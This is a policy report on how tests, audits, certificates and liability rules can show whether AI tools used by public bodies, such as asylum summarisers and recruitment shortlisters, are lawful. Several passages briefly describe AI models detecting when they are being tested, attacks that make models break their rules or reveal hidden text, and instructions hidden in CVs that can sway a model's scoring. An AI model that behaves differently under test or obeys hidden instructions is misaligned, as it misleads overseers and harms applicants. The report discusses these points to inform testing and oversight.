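Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports that a Home Office spokesperson responded, "AI will not decide asylum claims." The department had earlier said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that decision-makers must still review the full transcript. If staff do so in practice, that is a good answer to part of the opinion, but it does not address whether applicants should know about the summary.

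An MP later asked how the department had measured the tools' error rates. In *Asylum*, a written answer dated 20 April, the minister, Alex Norris (2026), repeated the pilot's figures and added that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the methods. He did not define an inaccurate summary or say what error rate would be acceptable. He said that the summary tool had "not yet" gone into operational use, though Open Rights Group dates the two tools' roll-outs to July 2025 and April 2026.

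The Home Office also says its equality impact assessments show compliance with the equality duty, but it declined a request in July 2025 to publish them. It is better placed than South Wales Police was, because it looked for differences between groups. However, the duty continues after a pilot ends, and the Home Office knows its pilot was too small to rule out bias.

### One failed requirement is enough

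Test results did more to expose possible breaches than to prove that a use was lawful. A public body must meet every legal requirement that applies, so a claimant needs to show only one failure. South Wales Police lost on equality because it had no test of its facial recognition system. It would still have lost on the legal basis if it had had an excellent test.

Each favourable result also came with conditions. NPL found no significant bias in the cameras at a threshold of 0.6, but a force that chose a lower threshold could not rely on that finding. The Home Office found no harm to decisions, but only when specialists had removed the faulty summaries.

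Even if the cameras made no mistakes, the police would have to justify scanning the faces of 1.7 million people in London, almost none of whom they were looking for.

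## Certificates, audits and benchmarks written from legal text

Buyers of many other products rely on tests to help establish that what they buy is legal. A French hospital that orders an infusion pump doesn't investigate whether the pump may lawfully be on the market, because it carries a CE mark. A haulage firm likewise relies on checks of a new lorry's brakes, and a bakery on checks of the guard on a dough mixer. In each case, someone has checked the design against requirements that come from legislation. The same approach might work for AI.

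The standards behind these checks can be specific enough to turn a vague legal duty to make devices safe into something a laboratory can check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) updated the list of standards for medical devices, including those for neurosurgical implants, sterilisation and small-bore connectors for liquids and gases. The connector standards exist because hospital staff have sometimes attached a feeding tube to a drip, with fatal results. Connectors for different uses now have different shapes, so the wrong tube shouldn't fit.

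### From an intended purpose to a certificate

Conformity assessment is a formal check that a product meets set legal requirements for its intended purpose. Suppose the city council's supplier also wants to sell its shortlisting assistant in France, where the EU's AI Act normally treats recruitment tools as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier will go through these steps:

1. It states the intended purpose, such as ranking written applications for customer-service jobs so that a manager can choose whom to interview.
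2. It works out which legal requirements apply. For a high-risk AI system, they cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It looks for standards that turn those requirements into specific things to do or measure.
4. It tests the assistant and records the evidence.
5. It signs a declaration that the assistant conforms and adds the CE mark. For some products, an outside body must first check the evidence and issue a certificate.
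6. It monitors the assistant in use, reports serious incidents and repeats the assessment after any substantial change.

Recruitment tools do not need to be assessed by an outside body. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that can require such an assessment. A CE mark on the assistant would therefore be the supplier's own signed promise that it complies with the Act, and would not show that an independent tester had checked it. The supplier could face a fine if the promise were false.

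The promise would still be useful to Lyon's city council, because the supplier would be accepting legal responsibility for the product and would have documents that the authorities can inspect. But the council itself would have to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, check that the data it enters is suitable, monitor the results, and carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act's preamble states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws, such as data protection law.

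Approving a product is separate from permitting a particular use of it. Type approval, for example, lets a manufacturer sell thousands of cars after testing a few, but drivers must still obey speed limits. A certificate also covers only the stated purpose. If a hospital buys software certified for finding fractures in adults and uses it on children, it needs other evidence that the software works for them.

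The last step, monitoring, matters because products can behave differently after a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could detect an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval rules. Some AI models can also detect tests, so an AI certificate based only on laboratory results could have the same weakness.

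### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), machinery makers use such standards to simplify compliance and support the CE mark. A manufacturer can usually choose another method but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

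The European Commission's request for AI standards limits the presumption of conformity to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". If the supplier followed a standard on record-keeping, that would not create a presumption that its assistant was accurate.

Most of the AI standards do not exist yet. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, with the rest still in development.

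That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it enters into force on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance and says it isn't specific to any sector. The standard could help the supplier organise its testing, but it can't determine what share of strong applicants a recruitment tool may miss.

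The delay is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity.

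Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't fix. Waiting for standards before enforcing rules that depend on them makes sense, but only if the standards arrive.

In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness about how standards bodies reach their decisions. Standards committees include people who work for the companies that will have to follow the standards. If a committee decides how much testing a recruitment tool needs, its choice affects every applicant, although few of them will ever hear of the committee.

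The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to its code of practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. But according to the Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Following the code is a recognised way for a developer to show that it meets its duties, but authorities don't have to presume that it does.

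### Turning the AI Act into scores

Researchers had already tried to turn the Act into tests that anyone could run. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated each duty in the Act into technical requirements and looked for existing benchmarks that measured them. They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 language models. Each benchmark gave a score from 0 to 1, and they averaged the scores, first under each of the Act's ethical principles and then overall.

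Some of the translations are much closer to the law than others:

| Duty in the AI Act | What COMPL-AI measured |
|---|---|
| People must know that they are dealing with AI | Whether the model denied being human in 74 invented scenarios |
| Systems must resist attempts to manipulate them | Whether hand-written attacks made the model break its rules or reveal hidden text |
| Developers must have a policy on copyright | Whether the model reproduced passages from copyrighted books |
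| Systems must avoid discriminatory effects | Whether a person's sex changed the model's judgement of their income, and whether recommendations varied between groups |
| Deployers must be able to interpret the output | Whether the model's confidence matched how often it answered general questions correctly |

The first test is close to the duty. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that the last one is a substitute, used because they had no good way to look inside a large model. It measures the model's confidence about trivia, which would do little to help a manager understand why an applicant scored 62 out of 100.

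GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 0.84, and two small models scored lowest, at 0.72. Fairness and non-discrimination scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.68, while robustness and safety scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.83.

Two of the results are better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data because the benchmark failed to detect memorised data in any of them. They all got zero for traceability because none had a built-in watermark identifying its text as machine-made.

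The overall score also hides failures. GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the five principles that COMPL-AI could test average out like this:

(0.83 + 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.68 + 0.98) ÷ 5 = 0.84.

If its fairness score had been zero instead of 0.68, its overall score would still have been 0.70, just below that of the two weakest models. Guldimann and colleagues used a simple average because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. That is a good reason to weight them equally, but no court would excuse an employer's discrimination because its privacy protections were excellent. The paper also gives the separate scores, which are more useful to a lawyer.

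Several duties escaped measurement:

- Human oversight imposed no technical requirement on the model, since it concerns how people deploy and control a system.
- The ease of correcting or reversing a result had no agreed measure, and depends heavily on the rest of the system.
- The researchers found no reliable way to measure how well a model can explain its output.
- They could not check the suitability of training data because developers had not released it.
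- For the fundamental rights impact assessment, COMPL-AI could only summarise the model's other scores, because much of that assessment depends on the use.

Better tools might one day measure explanations, and developers could give testers access to training data. But testing a model alone can't measure human oversight, because the person overseeing it isn't part of the test.

The paper says its findings are consistent with earlier work that found no model fully compliant. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) repeats that conclusion but omits the paper's warning that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. The Act sets no pass mark on these benchmarks, and its duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so a low score in 2024 was not a breach.

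The 12 models are now obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. LatticeFlow AI, one of the organisations behind COMPL-AI, used the framework in early 2025 to test two small models from DeepSeek. Guldimann and colleagues had hoped their work would inform the code of practice, but the finished code doesn't contain a set of benchmarks with pass marks.

Developers still largely choose their own tests. In January 2026 James Drayson, who runs the British AI company Locai Labs, described the situation to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as "the Wild West". He attributed this partly to weak regulation and partly to the variety of models and uses.

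### New York's bias audits

New York City requires employers to publish numbers about their hiring tools. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer can't use such a tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The auditor must be independent. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

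The audit's main result is the impact ratio. The regulations collected with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) define it as

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group.

If the tool selects candidates, the rate is the share of the group it selects. In the council's larger recruitment round, with 200 men and 200 women, the women's impact ratio was 0.70.

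If the tool only scores candidates and the employer chooses the cut-off, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. With the same spread of scores as before, about 112 men and 88 women would score above it, a ratio of women to men of 0.79. But if the employer interviewed only the top 33 applicants, 20 men and 13 women, the ratio would be 0.65, so the published figure of 0.79 would make the process look fairer to women than it was.

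Even so, the audit could detect the disadvantage from career breaks that a name-changing test misses, because the impact ratio compares the men and women who actually applied. But *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early effects, notes that the audits measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender. An employer could therefore publish excellent ratios for a tool that rejected most disabled applicants.

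An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, who may differ from its own in qualifications and work history.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in its FAQ that employers don't have to take any particular action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. But it might well be breaking other discrimination laws, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence. Employers with the worst results therefore have a good reason not to publish them.

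Few companies have published audits. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding published results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* later checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on 18 of them, fewer than 5%.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools because managers had enough say in the decision. Outsiders can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, and the study's title refers to this problem.

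New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's own enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The gap suggests that the department's checks were missing many potential breaches.

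Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for breaches itself. It has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Relying on complaints was always likely to work badly, because applicants who never receive the required notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

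### Four legal roles for a result

A published impact ratio could support a discrimination claim, but it gives the employer no immunity from one. Lawyers can use the same result in different ways, and each use requires something different:

| Legal role | What it requires | Can a general-purpose model's results fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a breach | A rule that the tested behaviour breaks or helps to break | Rarely, and mostly against the developer or supplier |
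| Presumption of compliance | A law that grants the presumption | Not at present |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A connection between the test and the deployer's use | Partly, alongside other evidence |
| Background information | A sound test, correctly described | Yes |

Test results could help prove a breach of a new EU ban. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market AI systems intended to generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A tester who repeatedly obtained the images with simple prompts would have strong evidence against the provider, while good results from the provider's own tests would support its defence.

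The same result would prove nothing against most of the system's customers. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so a travel agency that used the same system for holiday brochures would not be in breach. The ban applies to systems, so a test of the bare model with the product's filters switched off would be weaker evidence, even against the provider.

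A presumption of compliance exists only where a law creates one. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, so their test results can't create a presumption under the AI Act. Even if the Commission requested and listed such standards, they would cover the developer's duties, and the council would still have to show that it needed the assistant and that any disadvantage to women was justified.

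Model-level results are more useful as evidence of care. A council that used the published tests to question its supplier and direct its own testing would be in a much stronger position than South Wales Police, which relied on its supplier's assurances. But if the tests showed a serious bias in hiring and the council ignored them, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

The council could use a result without legal status as background information, to rule out a weak model or decide what to test first.

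### A model without a purpose

The main obstacle to giving model-level results a stronger role is that a general-purpose model has no fixed intended purpose. Conformity assessment starts with that purpose, and the later steps depend on it. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but nobody can say what level is appropriate for a model that might rank job applicants, summarise asylum interviews or write poems. A 5% error rate could be acceptable when drafting a newsletter but disastrous when calculating drug doses.

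The other obstacles could shrink over time if committees finish standards, researchers invent better tests, and developers give testers more access. But a model that its developer deliberately built for many purposes would still have no single purpose.

Some duties matter whatever a model is used for. Few legitimate uses require a model to claim that it is human, reveal private details from its training data or obey instructions hidden in a CV. A standard could set limits on such behaviour for the model itself, which would leave deployers with less to check. COMPL-AI's 74 invented scenarios are a rough version of such a test. But a model could meet all of these general requirements and still be bad at judging applications.

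The supplier provides the missing purpose when it builds a recruitment product and says what the product is for. From December 2027, EU buyers can expect most new products of this kind to come with a declaration of conformity. A British council has no equivalent right, but it could ask for the same documents if the supplier also sells in the EU.

A deployer sometimes sets a system's purpose without realising it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use it was not sold for can take on the provider's duties. If staff at Lyon's city council used an ordinary office chatbot instead of the specialist product to rank applicants, the council might have to carry out the whole conformity assessment itself.

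## Who should produce the evidence that deployers lack

A British council can ask its supplier for European compliance documents, but the supplier is free to refuse. Much of what deployers know about their AI products is available only because someone chose to publish it or a buyer negotiated for it. In 2026, two parliamentary committees called for new legal duties on developers. Other proposals would have AISI, private testing firms or deployers acting together produce more of the evidence.

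### What reaches a deployer now

The largest developers release each major model with a long document, often called a system card, that describes their own tests of it. These tests, much like AISI's, focus on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how the model behaves when it acts alone. No UK law requires a developer to publish a system card or specifies what it must contain. A council that read the whole card for the model inside its shortlisting assistant might find a page on bias, but probably nothing on ranking applications for customer-service jobs.

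In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give suppliers who build on it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum that the developer must provide, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size and design, accepted inputs, licence and some information about its training data. The list does not include test results. A supplier could argue that nobody can understand a model's limits without them, but the developer could point to the annex in reply.

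Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to answer suppliers' further questions, normally within 14 days. Developers of free, open models are exempt from the duty unless the model is among the most capable.

All of this goes to the supplier. Deployers have their own right to information under Article 13, which covers high-risk systems. The instructions for such a system must state how accurate it is, how the provider measured that accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. That last item could be the most useful part of the file for Lyon's city council, but the rule won't apply to recruitment tools until December 2027.

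British deployers depend on their contracts. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that central government buys software on standard terms, with mandatory clauses on data protection, security and the ability to audit a product. He added that the effectiveness of these terms depends on the people who enforce them, and that another minister was responsible for procurement.

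Lord Murray, a member of the committee, cited a 2024 example in which an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for benefit fraud had produced discriminatory outcomes. He said the government learned of this through campaigners' efforts. If so, a department with far more buying power than any council had failed to get that evidence from its own system.

### Who pays when the product is at fault

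In a report published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

Developers and suppliers pass liability on mainly through contracts. Suppose 18 women win discrimination claims against the council over its shortlist, and each receives £5,000. The council owes them £90,000 whatever its contract with the supplier says. If the supplier's terms limit its own liability to a year's fee of £15,000, the council must pay the other £75,000 itself, and the supplier may have no claim against the developer. A court can strike out an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms, but the council would have to risk a second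 case to find out whether this limit is unreasonable.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, is less worried than the committee. Its July 2026 statement concludes that English private law can largely deal with harm from AI without special rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reports the taskforce's view that contracts will generally decide who bears the cost within a supply chain. Where there is no relevant contract, the law of negligence often applies, and it is more likely to make careless users and developers of narrowly targeted products liable. *AI liability clarified* explains that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. It adds that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when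 a competent colleague would have.

The taskforce and the committee could both be right. Courts may have all the concepts they need to decide who pays, but may still put the cost on organisations that could not have found the fault. The rule on foreseeable harm could also discourage testing a little, because a developer that tests for hiring bias and finds it would struggle to argue later that the bias was unforeseeable. A developer that doesn't test could still be liable, though, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

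Narayan defended the current arrangement. He said that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other statistical method, and confirmed that organisations using AI, including government departments, remain accountable for discriminatory results. Most regulators check compliance after a product's release, while AISI studies the most advanced models beforehand. Narayan called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

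Under that arrangement, nobody in government has to check a recruitment tool for discrimination before it reaches applicants. AISI examines AI systems early but has not focused on bias since its remit changed in 2025, and the equality regulator can act on bias but normally does so after the event. When the MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked whether anyone had completed an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, Narayan replied that he had not seen one covering AI as a whole.

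The regulators had given evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights three weeks earlier. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said her organisation has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. But it lacks money. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small rise expected for the coming year, and she put the cut over ten years at 35%. She wanted the government to fund the existing regulators properly before doing anything else.

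Stephenson also described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because face recognition software failed to recognise him. The EHRC supported his case, which he could not have afforded alone, but its budget is frozen and it can do this for very few people.

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, the ICO will be able to require a technical report from an outside expert and make the provider pay for it. William Malcolm of the ICO said such reports could show how a provider had built and tested a system, including for bias. This power may matter more to deployers than the committee's complaints suggest, because it would come close to a compulsory test of a particular product. But the ICO would use it only in selected cases, and it covers the use of personal data, so it can't replace routine testing.

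### Duties on developers, and approval in advance

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes an alternative in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which announced the report. A new Act would require everyone in the supply chain to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable checks to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The duty would be heavier for those with more influence over the system and for more serious risks. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the committee regards the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point, and would set broad principles in law and leave the details to codes of practice.

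Requiring developers to produce some of the evidence would avoid much repeated work. Suppose 400 organisations use products built on the same model, and each pays £5,000 to check whether the model follows instructions hidden in a document. Together they spend £2 million. The developer could run a much more thorough check for £100,000, and only the developer can retrain the model if it fails.

A developer can't test for uses it doesn't know about. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing, told the committee that testing a general model such as an LLM can be extremely challenging, and recommended continuing evaluation for the setting where people will use the system. If the duty is vague, a developer might write a long document about general risks, or it might forbid recruitment in its terms of use. Any supplier who built a recruitment tool would then be in breach, and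 liability would again move down the supply chain.

A narrower duty would probably achieve more. The law could require developers to test for the few faults that matter in almost any use, such as obeying hidden instructions, and pass the results to suppliers. It could then require suppliers to test the finished product for the purpose they advertise, and give those results to customers. Suppliers are better placed than developers to run this second test because they know what the product will be used for, such as ranking job applicants.

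The committee also wants prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights. No regulator can currently test these systems before release or keep them off the market. Under an approval scheme, someone competent would review the evidence before any applicant missed out on a job, and a council without technical staff could rely on that review to some extent.

Approval would take a lot of work, though perhaps less than its critics fear. The Open Rights Group counted over 1,500 public contracts for AI in its paper on the public sector. If 500 of them involved high-risk systems and each took an official 30 working days to assess, that would be 15,000 working days, or a year's work for about 70 people. Ofcom alone employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Private employers would add many more applications.

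A bigger problem is that the product keeps changing. A medicine stays the same after the regulator approves it, whereas a supplier can replace the model inside a recruitment tool overnight. The regulator would have to decide which changes need fresh approval. If every change did, suppliers would keep old and faulty models in place to avoid the delay. If few did, the product in use would soon differ from the one approved. Narayan told the committee that AI is more like the internet than like a medicine. That may be true of a general-purpose model, but it is less convincing for a product sold only to rank job applicants.

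### Independent checks, and the government's replies

*Guardrails for growth*, the November report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is mainly about the most advanced models. It identifies ten gaps, including no legal right of access for AISI, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It also calls for better redress for people harmed by AI, and protection for whistleblowers.

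As an example of why outside checks matter, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Andy Burnham at the 30 November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to Byrne's transcript. A company can have sound reasons for a redaction, since some details would help attackers, but readers can't judge those reasons without seeing the text. An evaluator with a legal right to publish would be in a stronger position to contest a redaction.

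The government's main objection, as Jonathan Reynolds put it, is that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. Deployers have a different reason to be cautious about the proposal, which is that independent checks on whether a model could escape human control would be valuable to everyone but would provide little evidence about a recruitment tool. Two lesser-known gaps, in reporting and liability, matter more to the council. If another customer found that the assistant ignored the second page of some CVs, a reporting rule could alert the council to the fault, provided that the rule covered ordinary products as well as advanced models. Better liability rules would give the supplier a reason to fix the fault quickly.

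Neither committee has had a full answer. The government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November. Campaigners and academics wrote to Burnham on 17 November, and their letter, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), noted that no response had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed with no commitments. Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so the response to *Guardrails for growth* isn't due until January 2027.

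Ministers have hinted at what they might do. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter on 23 September, before the business committee reported, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the November hearing Burnham set out four principles for advanced AI: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne said the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report.

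The government's official position is softer than the committee's proposals. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. Within days Reynolds had ruled out compulsory independent tests, so the government seems to accept verification in principle without, for now, requiring it.

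### A wider job for AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support the firms that test AI for others. AISI would develop Inspect, its testing software, into the industry's standard tool, which would cut costs for new firms and give British firms staff who already know how to use it. AISI would also help define what a testing firm must be able to do before it can evaluate AI for critical services such as energy and water. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers, could then certify the firms that qualify. This would give public bodies a list of suitable testers, which private buyers could also use.

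Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that no other public body is better placed than AISI to produce the evidence that deployers lack. They acknowledge that this goes beyond AISI's current remit and would need a deliberate political decision.

They warn against stretching AISI's technical staff too thinly, and say AISI should not become a research funder or take charge of spreading AI through the public sector. That warning has become more pressing since they published it on 17 November, because Burnham has offered AISI's help to companies and other governments, and promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Budget provided another £500 million, but this also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Hiring may be a tighter limit than funding, because AISI competes for specialists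 with companies that pay much more.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommends in *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right* that AISI support outside assessments of AI safety but never become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Keeping the two roles separate could be difficult. If firms had to meet AISI's requirements to win public contracts, AISI would in effect control access to part of the market, even if UKAS issued the certificates.

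AISI's subject matter is a more basic limitation for ordinary employers. A testing firm that learned its methods from AISI would be good at testing for cyber-attacks and jailbreaks, but no better than before at finding indirect discrimination. The cheapest useful step might be for AISI to maintain Inspect while the ICO and the EHRC paid specialists to write Inspect tests on personal data and equality. This would take little of AISI's time, and any testing firm could use the tests.

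### Who pays the tester

The UK government would prefer a private assurance market to produce this evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK's assurance sector already provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thinks it could grow to nearly £20 billion with the right help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how, and examines the obstacles to a trustworthy market, including uneven quality, a shortage of skills and testers' difficulty in getting information from the companies they assess.

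The roadmap starts with a code of ethics and a skills framework for individual testers, whose profession is new. Accrediting whole firms is harder at this stage. UKAS can confirm that a laboratory measures lead in drinking water correctly because scientists agree on how to measure it. There is no agreed way to measure whether a recruitment tool is good at finding customer-service staff, so an accreditor would have little to check a firm's method against.

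A supplier that commissions a test chooses the testing firm, may influence the questions and can hire another firm next year. Even a skilled tester may therefore hesitate to upset the supplier. Accountants and credit rating agencies have faced the same problem for decades.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules on who chooses and pays the tester can make a large difference, even when the testers belong to the same profession. Factories there had to hire their own auditors to check their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to have auditors who were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked by repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers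 changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered most. Chimney smoke is also much easier to remeasure than the quality of a shortlist.

The council could apply part of this by choosing the tester itself and using the contract to require the supplier's cooperation. But if the assistant costs £15,000 a year and a proper test costs £30,000, it would not make sense for one council to buy the test alone. Forty councils using the same product could split the cost at £750 each.

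### Testing together

Singapore's pilot paired deployers with testers, and the AI Verify Foundation drew four main lessons from their work. The pairs had to decide what could go wrong in the particular use, because a general idea of safety gave them little to test. They seldom had suitable test data and often had to create it. Checking only the final answer could miss the cause of a fault, so it helped to examine the intermediate steps. Many used a language model to mark the answers, but found that people had to design the marking carefully and check it.

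Each lesson would change how the council ran its own test. A tester who looked only at the assistant's scores might conclude that it undervalues experience abroad. By examining the intermediate steps, the tester could discover that the CV-reading software had dropped foreign employers' names before the text reached the model. The council would then need to replace that software but could keep the model.

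The pilot's results are mostly about how to test, so they don't show how many of the 17 products were good enough or whether customers fared better afterwards. But the deployers, who all volunteered, found testers, gave them access to real products and got usable results within a few months, without any new law. Singapore followed the pilot with a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The same approach might suit British councils, which already buy many services jointly.

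Pooling would also help with the small number of disabled applicants in any one council's recruitment round. If 30 councils each had 30 disabled applicants, they would have 900 between them. An assistant that shortlisted disabled people at the overall rate of 10% would pick about 90, with a standard deviation of

√(900 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.

If it picked only 63, or 7%, the shortfall would be three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 500. In a single council, the same bias would put two disabled applicants on the shortlist instead of three, a difference nobody would notice.

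An independent clearinghouse could collect the figures. It would gather test results and fault reports from many organisations and share what it learned without revealing which council had the worst record. NASA has run a similar confidential reporting system for American pilots since 1976, on behalf of the aviation regulator. Pilots who report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and they may speak more freely because NASA cannot punish them.

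Councils would have less protection than pilots. A record showing that the assistant disadvantaged disabled people could help a claimant, and a court might order a council to disclose it. Suppliers might also forbid customers to share results, as some software licences forbid the publication of performance tests. A clearinghouse would therefore need buyers to insist on the right to share results in their contracts, or a law granting it. Its averages could also mislead, because a tool might treat people fairly on average across 30 councils but badly in one that uses it for an unusual job.

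### Dividing the work

None of these bodies could produce all the missing evidence, and some of it is much cheaper for one of them than for the others. The council's two forms had eight fields that needed tests of its own system. Several of them draw on the same four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who could best produce it | What would make it happen |
|---|---|---|
| How often an instruction hidden in a CV raises its score | The developer for the model, the supplier for the product | A legal duty to test and pass on the results |
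| Share of strong applicants missed, for each kind of CV | The supplier or a testing firm, using the council's past applications | A contract term, and a lawful way to share the applications |
| Shortlisting rates by sex, race, age and disability | Many councils together | Equality records in a common format, and a neutral body to combine them |
| How far the scores sway managers, and whether managers alone do better | The council | A few days of managers' time |

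The second row is difficult because the applicants gave the council their CVs to apply for a job, and the council would need a legal basis for using them in a test. It could run the test on its own computers or remove identifying details first, though models can often infer a candidate's background from what remains. It would also have to decide which past applicants were strong, but it has no record of how well the people it rejected would have done. Experienced managers could grade a sample without seeing the original decisions.

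No outside body knows how the council's managers behave, but the council could learn a good deal from a simple trial. Two managers could each review the same two sets of 100 old applications. One would use the assistant only for the first set, and the other only for the second. The council could plant 20 badly wrong scores in each set and count how many the managers correct. At six minutes an application without the assistant and two minutes with it, each manager would need about 13 hours. If they let most of the planted errors through, the council would know that its human check was failing before any real applicant depended on it.
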